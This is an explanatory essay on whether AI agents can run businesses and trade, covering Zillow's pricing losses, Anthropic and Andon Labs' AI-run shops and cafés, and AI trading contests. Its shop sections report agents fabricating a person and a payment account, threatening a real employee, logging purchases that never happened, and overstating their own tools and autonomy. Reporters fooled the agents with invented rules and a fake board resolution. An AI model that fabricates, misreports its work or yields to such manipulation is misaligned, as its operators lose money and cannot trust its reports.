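Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the June essay that the gap was one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He thought AI systems were worse at judging their own results and needed far more examples, but that both weaknesses were shrinking. He estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 3 × 10²³ operations and expected AI training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, over 3,000 times as many. That comparison supports both sides, because it shows how inefficiently models learn but also how much computing power companies can use to make up for it.

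Greenblatt also doubted that learning was usually the main obstacle. When he wrote, agents could not match people who had three hours for a software task, and he blamed general confusion and poor planning more than a lack of experience. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, saw a 50% chance of human-like continual learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up the necessary research, and imagined developers retraining models on recent work every week at first, and later every day.

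### Why Patel now expects faster progress

By November 2026, Patel's view had moved much closer to Kokotajlo's. Patel (2026) predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Part of his evidence comes from inside AI companies. After three months embedded at Anthropic, METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most increased their use from about $1,000 a day to more than $7,000 over the summer.

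Progress in mathematics influenced Patel even more. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel thinks this happened so quickly because answers in mathematics are easy to check, and he thinks the same is true of results in AI research. A researcher can change a training method and measure directly whether the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. If AI can make those improvements, he argues, it could compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into one year, and the resulting models would be better at everything, including learning.

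In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel still argues that current models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He now expects models to gain these abilities sooner, but that doesn't help a company deciding whether to give today's agent control of its bank account.

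The new forecast also depends on progress in checkable work spreading to work that is hard to check. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that most of the difficulty is in turning a fuzzy goal into a measure that AI can't game. Patel replies that good general measures exist, such as how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs, but doesn't think this will make models dramatically different in nature. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate hosted by Patel (2026), the economist Ege Erdil put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo, debating him, put it above 50%.

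### How Zillow lost money on a changing market

Zillow, an American property website, lost heavily in 2021 when the housing market changed. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. The company staked billions of dollars on forecasts from its pricing software, although the software was not an AI agent and could not choose its own aims.

Zillow's algorithm had to estimate what a home was worth and how that value would change. The company planned to charge sellers a fee of 5% to 9% and resell the homes at a profit, and its chief executive, Rich Barton, hoped for up to $20 billion in annual revenue within three to five years, according to Fortune (2022). According to an investor lawsuit, a pricing expert visited each home and adjusted the Zestimate, Zillow's automatic valuation, and models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its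 value would change in that time. In February 2021, Zillow began making initial offers in some markets without the expert.

Zillow's home-buying business needed accurate forecasts three to six months ahead. On its November 2021 earnings call, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to keep its average result per home within 2% of breaking even, or within $8,000 on a $400,000 home.

For individual homes, the Zestimate was less accurate than that. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for unlisted homes. Errors that differ from home to home partly cancel out across thousands of purchases, but an error about the whole market affects every home, so buying more homes doesn't reduce it. Sellers are also more likely to accept an offer that is too high.

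In the first half of 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models predicted, and the company made an average of 5.76% per home in the second quarter. Prices rose much more slowly in the second half, and Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% per home in the fourth quarter.

A simple model can overestimate or underestimate future prices even if prices never fall. For example, it might predict that prices will grow as much in the next six months as they did in the last six. The figures below are invented.

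| Six-month period | Predicted growth | Actual growth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 5% | 3 points too low |
| Second | 5% | 9% | 4 points too low |
| Third | 9% | 4% | 5 points too high |

In the first two periods, the company makes a good profit on each home but loses many sellers to higher bidders. In the third, sellers accept readily and the company overpays. If managers had corrected for the previous error by adding four points to the third forecast, that forecast would have been nine points too high.

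Zillow kept buying homes as the forecasts went wrong. It bought 9,680 in the third quarter and sold 3,032, Michigan Public (2021) reported. Because it was buying about three homes for every one it sold, the company could not yet know how most of its recent purchases would turn out, which would have made it hard for any person or program to learn from them.

In mid-October, Zillow paused new purchases for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying business. By then it held about 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy another 8,200, according to Williams (2021), so its inventory kept growing after it had decided to stop buying.

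In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million and forecast another $240 million to $265 million in losses, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It also planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. The segment that included Zillow Offers lost $422 million before tax in that quarter and $881 million in all of 2021. The Real Deal (2022) reported an average loss of about $25,000 per home sold, before interest.

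### How much was the algorithm's fault?

Barton blamed forecasting, but the investors suing Zillow say managers made the losses worse. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their allegations. Zillow was missing its purchase targets, so it began a programme called Project Ketchup, which raised offers above the prices that its algorithm and human analysts had indicated. The increases averaged 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021. To save money, Zillow also asked contractors to renovate more homes for less pay. Many refused, and unsold homes piled up while the market slowed.

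The court accepted these allegations as true only to decide whether the case could proceed. A trial is due in September 2027, according to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*. But Zillow's defence seems to concede that the increases happened. Zillow argued that it did not reveal the "manual overlays" until later that November, according to court rulings it attached to a Supreme Court petition (Zillow, 2026). One of the rulings also records the investors' allegation that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter after the increases began.

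The alleged increases were about as large as the 5% to 7% loss Zillow expected per home. Without them, Zillow might have come close to breaking even on the homes it bought, though it would have bought fewer. Still, the models had been underestimating price growth when managers raised the offers, so some increase may have been reasonable. Zillow had also updated the Zestimate in June to react faster to market trends, but neither the update nor the managers' correction prepared the company for the slowdown.

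### Do people adapt better?

Zillow's competitors had trouble with the same market. The median markup on homes resold by Zillow and its competitors fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, according to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*. These companies all relied on algorithms, so we can't tell from these figures whether experienced human buyers would have done better. A fair test would have people and software price the same homes before and after the market turned, with no managers adjusting either set of offers.

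For AI agents, the equivalent test would give people and agents the same job, change the rules partway through, and measure what each lost before recovering. Patel's example of video games comes fairly close, because people master unfamiliar games much faster than current AI does. That supports the sceptics on learning speed, although games give quick and clear feedback, unlike house purchases. People may not keep this advantage, since Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. When AI does learn something, developers can copy the improvement to every agent at once, which isn't possible with people.

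People can also decide that a plan no longer makes sense. Barton told analysts that Zillow could fix its forecasts in most markets, but that the business had to become far larger to be consistently profitable, and a similar error might then endanger the whole company. He could have carried on, but he thought it naive to assume that nothing like 2021 would happen again. Zillow's pricing model could only produce prices. An agent with open-ended control of the business would have had to recognise for itself that it should stop buying homes.

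## What happened when AI agents ran real businesses?

Since early 2025, Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents outside the laboratory, has put them in charge of office vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The vending machines began to make money after several months of changes. The shop and the café were still losing money in the latest published figures. All of these businesses needed human help.

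### An office shop with too many discounts

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the company's first joint experiment with Andon Labs, in which an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices, and talked to customers over Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once.

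Claudius's emails never left the experiment. Those meant for wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which played the supplier without telling the agent and also restocked the fridge. The first phase therefore mostly tested commercial judgement.

Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused requests for harmful ones, but it was a poor trader. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind, though the six cans cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free. After one employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, others wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs, and the steepest fall in the shop's value came from a large purchase of cubes that it then sold at a loss. For a while it also told customers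 to send payments to an account it had made up.

Customers soon learned to ask for discounts. Claudius handed out discount codes, let other people cite them afterwards to bargain for lower prices, and gave some items away. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced it would end the codes, but offered them again within days.

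The oddest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' home address. The next morning, it offered to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees pointed out that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fool's Day and inventing a meeting in which the security team had explained everything as a joke. Anthropic never found out what caused the episode. Testing for this failure in advance would have been hard because nobody had anticipated it.

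Anthropic concluded it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and instructions could fix most of the problems. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

Other offices had similar trouble. By late August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines at AI and related companies, running on six models. They had sold more than $14,000 of goods, but none had made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly stepped in, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. By the agent's count, it had taken $40 for orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill. After someone questioned whether the business could afford this,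 the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

In another incident, someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Nobody received one, because a person still had to complete every purchase. In the Happy Hour case, the agent cancelled the orders itself, but only after someone questioned them.

### How the vending machines became profitable

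Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) covers a second phase with better results. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It could see what each item in stock had cost, track customers and orders, and compare suppliers in a web browser. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led to higher prices and longer but more realistic waits.

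The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to Anthropic's offices in New York and London. Weeks in which the locations made a combined loss became rare. A separate agent, Clothius, designed and ordered branded goods, many of which sold at a profit. Even some tungsten cubes made money, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser-etching machine and no longer had to pay others to engrave them.

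Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these can cost a shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night, including some about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour's management. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Seymour had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius, which is a problem for any company that hopes to use one AI to supervise another.

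We can't tell which change made the shop profitable, because Anthropic and Andon Labs altered the model, tools, instructions and division of labour over the same few months. The customers, who were Anthropic employees, had also grown tired of pushing for discounts, which may have made Claudius's job easier. To separate the causes, the researchers would have needed to run different versions side by side for similar customers, such as the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools.

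If the newer models made most of the difference, future ones might need less supervision and could be given more authority. But the improvement may have come mostly from the mandatory checks, which gave the agent less freedom in how it worked. Anthropic counts those checks among the changes that helped most, though this is its judgement from watching the shop.

Claudius still made mistakes that could have caused legal trouble. An engineer proposed fixing the price in advance for a large delivery of onions in January. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic had withheld the ability to make payments so that a person would check each purchase, so Claudius never had open-ended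 control of the profitable shop's money.

### What happened when reporters took over as customers

Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases in their newsroom. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (Stern, 2025) recounts how the agent gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish. Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine* reports that people approved the agent's orders at first, and that it could later spend up to $80 per order by itself. Early on, before the newsroom opened the chat to about 70 people, the agent told one reporter that it would not buy a PlayStation 5 under any conditions.

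Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, made up a newsroom rule and told Claudius that it was breaking the rule and had to stop charging. All the prices then dropped to zero, according to FlowingData. The newsroom added a second agent, Seymour Cash, but both agents accepted a fake board resolution that staff had produced, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*. The Decoder puts the losses at more than $1,000 in three weeks, while Stern's headline puts them at hundreds of dollars.

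The spending limit could not prevent this, because an agent can lose money by giving stock away as well as by buying too much. A minimum price in the checkout software would have stopped Barry's trick, no matter how convincing his story was. A PlayStation 5 costs several times $80, so a person should have had to approve that order.

The newsroom trial makes the profits at Anthropic look more fragile. Claudius could make money from customers who mostly wanted to buy things, but not from dozens of people competing to fool it. Most shops have few customers who would try, but an agent that controls a large sum would attract people with a much stronger motive to fool it than the reporters had.

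### A shop with a lease and employees

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, and gave Luna a debit card and the goal of making a profit. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, reports that Luna found painters and contractors, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired three people. Luna came much closer to open-ended control than the agents running vending machines had, although the bank balance still limited how much it could lose.

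Luna got the shop ready in time but scheduled no one to work on opening day, SFist (2026) reported. More scheduling errors later closed the shop for three days. Luna also ordered far too many candles, and it bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Within weeks of opening, the shop had lost $13,000. Luna had predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

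Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* relays figures from the German magazine Der Spiegel on the shop run by the AI agent Luna. After about four months, Luna had sold 800 products for about $25,000, and just under $62,000 of the budget remained. Usage fees for the AI model came to about $26,000, more than the shop's entire sales. Those fees averaged about $6,500 a month, enough to pay for 270 hours of work at the $24 an hour that Luna paid its best-paid employee. Anthropic had argued after the first phase of Project Vend that AI managers need not be perfect, only about as good as people and cheaper, but at those prices Luna was not obviously cheaper.

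The true loss was probably larger than the $38,000 fall in the bank balance, as a rough calculation shows:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Starting budget | $100,000 |
| Plus sales | $25,000 |
| Minus money left | $62,000 |
| Total spending from the account | $63,000 |
| AI usage fees | $26,000 |
| Four months' rent | $30,000 |
| Remainder for wages, stock and fitting out the shop | $7,000 |

At $22 an hour, the lower of Luna's two wage rates, $7,000 would pay for less than 20 hours of work a week over four months, with nothing left for stock. So Andon Labs almost certainly paid some of the shop's costs from other funds.

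Some of the losses came from decisions an experienced shopkeeper probably wouldn't have made. Luna priced a book at $48 although the price on its cover was $25. It never got permits for an awning and a sign, which employee Felix Carson said a human manager would have done long before. The shop also began with a rule against price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna what things cost, until staff ignored the rule and labelled the goods. Schäfer attributes the rule to Luna, but the founders told the New York Times that they had left out price tags themselves to make customers talk to the agent.

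Luna did have some successes. It invited local artists and traders to sell tea, ceramics and children's books in the shop, negotiated terms with them and hosted craft evenings.

### The first worker an AI decided to dismiss

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee, the first such case that the company knew of. The employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that the staff handbook, which Luna had written, required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. But Luna lost track of the handbook, and for months it gave informal warnings and arranged extra training instead. The late starts sometimes left the shop closed for hours.

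*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Luna, the agent, approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought the snacks anyway.

Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna first proposed a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after more guidance (MENA Startup Digest, *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*). People at Andon Labs, which formally employs the shop's staff, then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna next recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

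So the episode is weak evidence that an AI can manage staff alone, because people noticed that Luna had failed to act, told it where to look, and checked its answer. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. One of the remaining workers described being supervised by "a damn near non-entity" and told Pirate Wires (2026) that he worried more about Luna's failure to make money. Forgetting the handbook favoured the employee this time, but an agent that forgot it had approved someone's sick leave could fire a reliable worker.

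### Eggs but no stove in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month as the shop, with an agent called Mona that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and hired baristas. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that by early May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of just over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time set-up costs, so the results from those first weeks are little evidence of whether the café could eventually cover its expenses.

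Mona bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until staff warned that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too fast, it bought 22.5 kg of tinned ones for sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf, according to an Andon Labs post quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Mona ordered far too much bread on some days and missed the bakeries' deadlines on others, which left the café with no sandwiches to sell.

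Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thinks earlier orders had dropped out of the model's limited context. Ordinary stock-control software has kept records of orders for decades, so this problem at least should be easy to fix. The eggs are harder to explain by lost context, because Mona needed to connect a purchase with what the kitchen could cook.

### Could people have done better?

In June 2026, Lukas Petersson said that the AI-run vending machines had become almost boring after six months, and that after a year he didn't think humans could run them much better. He also estimated that it would take about two years before AI could run something like Walmart without people making the decisions, and about five years for health care (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Petersson accepts that agents do best in simple businesses, and that cafés and shops are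 messier because they involve contractors, staff and city regulators.

A trial at Fortune supports both parts of his view. About 25 of its journalists tried to trick an agent called Vendo while it bought supplies for a conference. One used Claude to forge instructions on hotel letterhead for Vendo to treat a request as official. Vendo rejected them, whereas the agents in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom had accepted a fake board resolution. But dozens of requests at once overwhelmed Vendo. It lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when it hadn't bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

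Andon Labs has not published a comparison with a person running a similar machine with the same budget and customers, which it would need to support Petersson's claim. Without one, a profit could reflect a good location as much as good management. Office machines have customers who walk past every day, and curiosity about AI probably attracts more. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) reports that some visitors to Andon Market said they had made a special trip after hearing about the experiment. On the other hand, few human shopkeepers face customers who try to trick them every day, so the agents might earn more from ordinary customers than they did from the vending machines.

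The same gap makes the losses hard to interpret. Many new shops with human owners also lose money in their first months. The founders did not expect Andon Market to be lucrative, and its store lead told Axios that the staff were "not pushing sales". One boutique and one café are also too few to separate the effect of the agent's ability from that of the location or the choice of business. Anthropic has released stronger models since the shop opened, and they might do better.

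Human help makes the agents look more independent than they were. At the end of Project Vend's second phase, Anthropic acknowledged that its agents still needed a great deal of support, including help getting out of trouble with customers. At Andon Market, Luna consults "the Board", a group of advisers at Andon Labs. When someone online asked for records separating human decisions from the AI's, Luna replied in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Luna's account is weak evidence because agents can misdescribe their own work. In 2025, an Andon Labs agent running on GPT-5 insisted that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and kept describing how the tool worked after a founder told it that the tool didn't exist. A record of every human intervention, with an estimate of the loss it prevented, would better show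 what an agent could earn alone.

Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the results. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says it is preparing for organisations that AI runs autonomously. Barmann, who covered the dismissal, called Andon Market a marketing tool. Yet the company has published many of its agents' worst mistakes and shows the shop's finances on its website. Its commercial interest is a better reason to be careful with broad claims, such as that humans could hardly do better, than to doubt the figures.

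Petersson advises large companies to build a "shadow copy", an AI that runs the business in parallel so that managers can see where it fails. A vending company could do this cheaply by having an agent and a human manager each write a weekly order for the same machine, then comparing both orders with what customers bought. That would test purchasing and forecasting without risking money, but not whether the agent could resist a customer with a fake board resolution, because customers would still deal with the human manager.

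## Can AI agents manage investments?

Investing should be easier to judge than shopkeeping, because anyone can compare an agent's returns with the market's. In public trials since 2025, some AI agents beat the market for a few weeks, but most agents in the best-known contests lost money. None of the trials lasted long enough to show whether an agent had investing skill, but they are better evidence of how much risk the agents took.

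### Why past prices are an unfair test

Investors usually test a strategy by backtesting, which means running it on old prices to see what it would have earned. This works reasonably well for a fixed rule such as "buy after three rising months", because the rule contains no information about what happened next. But a language model may have read about what happened next, a problem researchers call lookahead bias. ThinkAdvisor gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, when its training data cover that month.

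Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove them from its weights. Even if it can't recall exact prices, a model trained on text about Nvidia becoming one of the world's most valuable companies may rate the case for buying Nvidia in 2020 as unusually strong. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) report in *STOCKBENCH* that GPT-5, when asked about Apple's 2021 share price with its search function off, described the trend correctly.

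Researchers can avoid the bias by replaying only the months after a model's training data ends, but those months soon appear in the training data of newer models, which then need a new test. Researchers can also let agents trade live, since future prices can't be in any model's training data, but collecting a year of evidence then takes a year.

### What happened in Alpha Arena

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena. In October 2025, the startup Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each in real money and told them to make as much profit as possible, according to its paper *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency and let traders bet on a rise or fall with borrowed money. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, trading volumes and the state of its account, but no news.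 It then chose what to trade and how much to stake, without human intervention.

After 17 days of a crypto trading contest between six AI models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was up 22% and DeepSeek v3.1 was up 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had lost 31%, Grok 4 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 57% and GPT-5 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives different balances for the four losers. By either account, the six models together lost 28% to 30% of their combined $60,000.

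The result depended heavily on the closing date. Protos reported that Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October. In the final week, DeepSeek lost about half its balance and Qwen about two-fifths.

One of Claude's trades shows why the models' results swung so widely. On 19 October, with about $10,300 in its account, Claude bought bitcoin contracts worth about $67,000. It set one automatic exit 1.5% below the purchase price, which would have lost about a tenth of the account, and another 2.8% above. Claude reviewed the position 443 times in less than 16 hours and kept to its plan each time, until the price reached the upper exit and the trade made about $1,800. Just before the trade closed, the account was up 23%, but Claude finished the season down 31%. Claude followed its plan with more discipline than many people would, but the plan risked a large share of the account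 on a small move in one price.

With exits at those two distances, a trader has to win about 36% of the time to break even before fees. The six models won only 25% to 30% of their trades, although some of those trades had different exits. Fees reduced their returns further. Qwen, which came first, paid $1,654 in fees, more than 16% of its starting money.

The contest was deliberately hard. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, gave the models only long series of numbers, which he acknowledged language models are poor at reading. Nof1 also admitted that the trial was too short and too small to identify the best model.

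### The stock contests and the wait for season two

Nof1 ran four more contests at once for two weeks, beginning in November 2025. Eight models each received $10,000 per contest, or $320,000 altogether, to trade tokens that follow the prices of American technology shares such as Tesla and Nvidia. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), one contest was a baseline, one forced the models to cut losses strictly, one showed them their rivals' results, and one lifted the limits on borrowing.

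Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining about 35% in the contest where it could see its rivals and 12% across all four contests. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same instructions. Qwen had made only 43 trades in the entire first season, so its earlier low trading rate was a poor predictor of how it would trade in a new market.

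Season two had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1's investor SUI Group says the company plans to enter its own models, with web search, more time to reason and the ability to take several steps before trading. Nof1 also intends to run longer trials and compare the models with simple strategies such as buying and holding. Azhang told ThinkAdvisor that handing a model money and letting it go is "not a thing yet".

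### Six weeks of currency trading in Hong Kong

*Testing AI in the Real World*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, reported a calmer trial in July 2026. Ten models each started with $100,000 in April and traded for six weeks, mainly in currencies, though they could also trade an American share index and precious metals. The researchers prescribed no strategy and gave every model the same data, tools and borrowing terms. Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek.

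The school says the market data was live but doesn't say that the $100,000 accounts held real money, so they may have been practice accounts. Its announcement is also inconsistent about the winner. Qwen ranks first in the main results, but Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has the strongest return in a later passage on risk.

More trading did not bring better results. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made over 1,000 trades, while Qwen and Kimi made between 500 and 800. DeepSeek and Claude were among the biggest losers. GPT-5.4 took small positions and ended close to where it started, whereas GPT-5 lost 63% in Alpha Arena. GPT-5.4 may be more cautious, but the market and the rules were also different.

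### Do agents beat buying and holding?

A gain means little if the whole market rose, so three academic benchmarks compare agents with simply buying and holding the same assets.

Chen and colleagues tested 13 models on a replay of the market from March to June 2025, after the training data of most of the models ended. Each model had an imaginary $100,000 and could trade 20 large American shares once a day, using prices, company figures and recent news. They write in their summary that most models struggled to beat buying and holding, but in their results 8 of the 13 did, returning 1.1% to 2.5% against 0.4%. The replay charged no trading costs, which favours strategies that trade more often than buying and holding.

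Those leads are also small compared with the random variation between runs. In a separate experiment on the same 20 shares, the returns of one model, GPT-OSS-120B, had a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points across three runs, nearly twice the best model's lead over buying and holding. When the researchers tested other months, every model did worse than buying and holding while the market fell and better while it rose.

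*AI-TRADER* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from another team at the University of Hong Kong, tested six models with live prices and made them find their own information. The models traded American and Chinese shares for about five weeks and cryptocurrencies for two. Three beat a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, but none beat the Chinese index. All six lost between 12% and 19% in cryptocurrencies, and only DeepSeek lost less than the index, which fell 14%.

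DeepSeek made both good and bad decisions. On 10 October 2025, it found news of planned tariffs on Chinese goods, cut its technology holdings from about 99% of the portfolio to 70%, and avoided part of a sharp fall. Two weeks later, it missed a rise in Chinese shares because it had relied on a single news report without checking it.

The third benchmark, Agent Market Arena, tested whether the model or the design of the agent built around it matters more. In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined five models with four agent designs and had each combination trade two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in simulated portfolios during August and September 2025. The agent design affected results more than the model did. One design, which imitates a hedge fund with a team of sub-agents, lost the same 29.15% on Tesla with all five models.

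Qian and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that agents can consistently outperform buying and holding. Only 23 of the 80 combinations of agent design, model and asset beat that strategy, and 16 of those were for BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell. None of the 20 agents trading Tesla earned as much as an investor who kept the shares.

### How little a few weeks can prove

The Sharpe ratio is a common measure of investing performance. It is the average yearly return above that of a very safe asset, such as short-term government debt, divided by the standard deviation of those yearly returns. A fund that earns 8 percentage points more than the safe asset on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Few funds sustain a ratio much higher than that for decades.

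To see whether luck could explain a fund's record, an analyst compares the average return with the uncertainty in that average. If returns in different years are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the average over *T* years has a standard error of σ/√*T*. Dividing the average return by this error gives a number called *t*:

*t* = average return ÷ (σ/√*T*) = Sharpe ratio × √*T*

By a common convention, a *t* of at least 2 counts as reasonable evidence of a real effect. A strategy that earns no more than the safe asset in the long run would reach that threshold by luck only about 2% of the time. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to reach it, because 0.5 × √16 = 2. To reach it in six weeks, or about 0.115 years, a trader would need a ratio of 5.9.

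| Trial | Length | Sharpe ratio needed for *t* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, stock contests | 2 weeks | 10.2 |
| Alpha Arena, first season | 17 days | 9.3 |
| AI-Trader, American shares | 38 days | 6.2 |
| Hong Kong currency trial | 6 weeks | 5.9 |
| Agent Market Arena | 2 months | 4.9 |
| StockBench | 4 months | 3.5 |
| A good long-run fund | 16 years | 0.5 |

Even a statistically significant result can be misleading. The best agent trading Tesla in Agent Market Arena had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, which gives a *t* of about 2.6. But holding Tesla had a ratio of 6.00, which is also significant, because the shares rose 47% in two months. A better test would apply the same formula to the agent's return minus the return from holding the asset.

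A contest with many entries can also produce a winner by chance. If 32 independent traders each had a 2% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one would pass is about even. Qwen3-Max won Alpha Arena's cryptocurrency season in early November 2025, but it came fifth of six in AI-Trader's two-week cryptocurrency trial, which began just before that season ended.

A few weeks of trading is too short to show whether a model has skill, so sceptics can't treat losses over such a period as proof that it has none.

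### Would better data or more secrecy change the picture?

Most human fund managers trail the market too. Professional investors own so much of the market that their average return before costs has to be close to the market's, and costs pull it lower. AI traders face the same problem, and those that trade constantly pay more in trading costs. ThinkAdvisor reports that the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 trading contests for AI models. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. It is fair to compare AI models with human managers on beating the market, but losing a third of the money in two weeks is a much worse failure than trailing an index.

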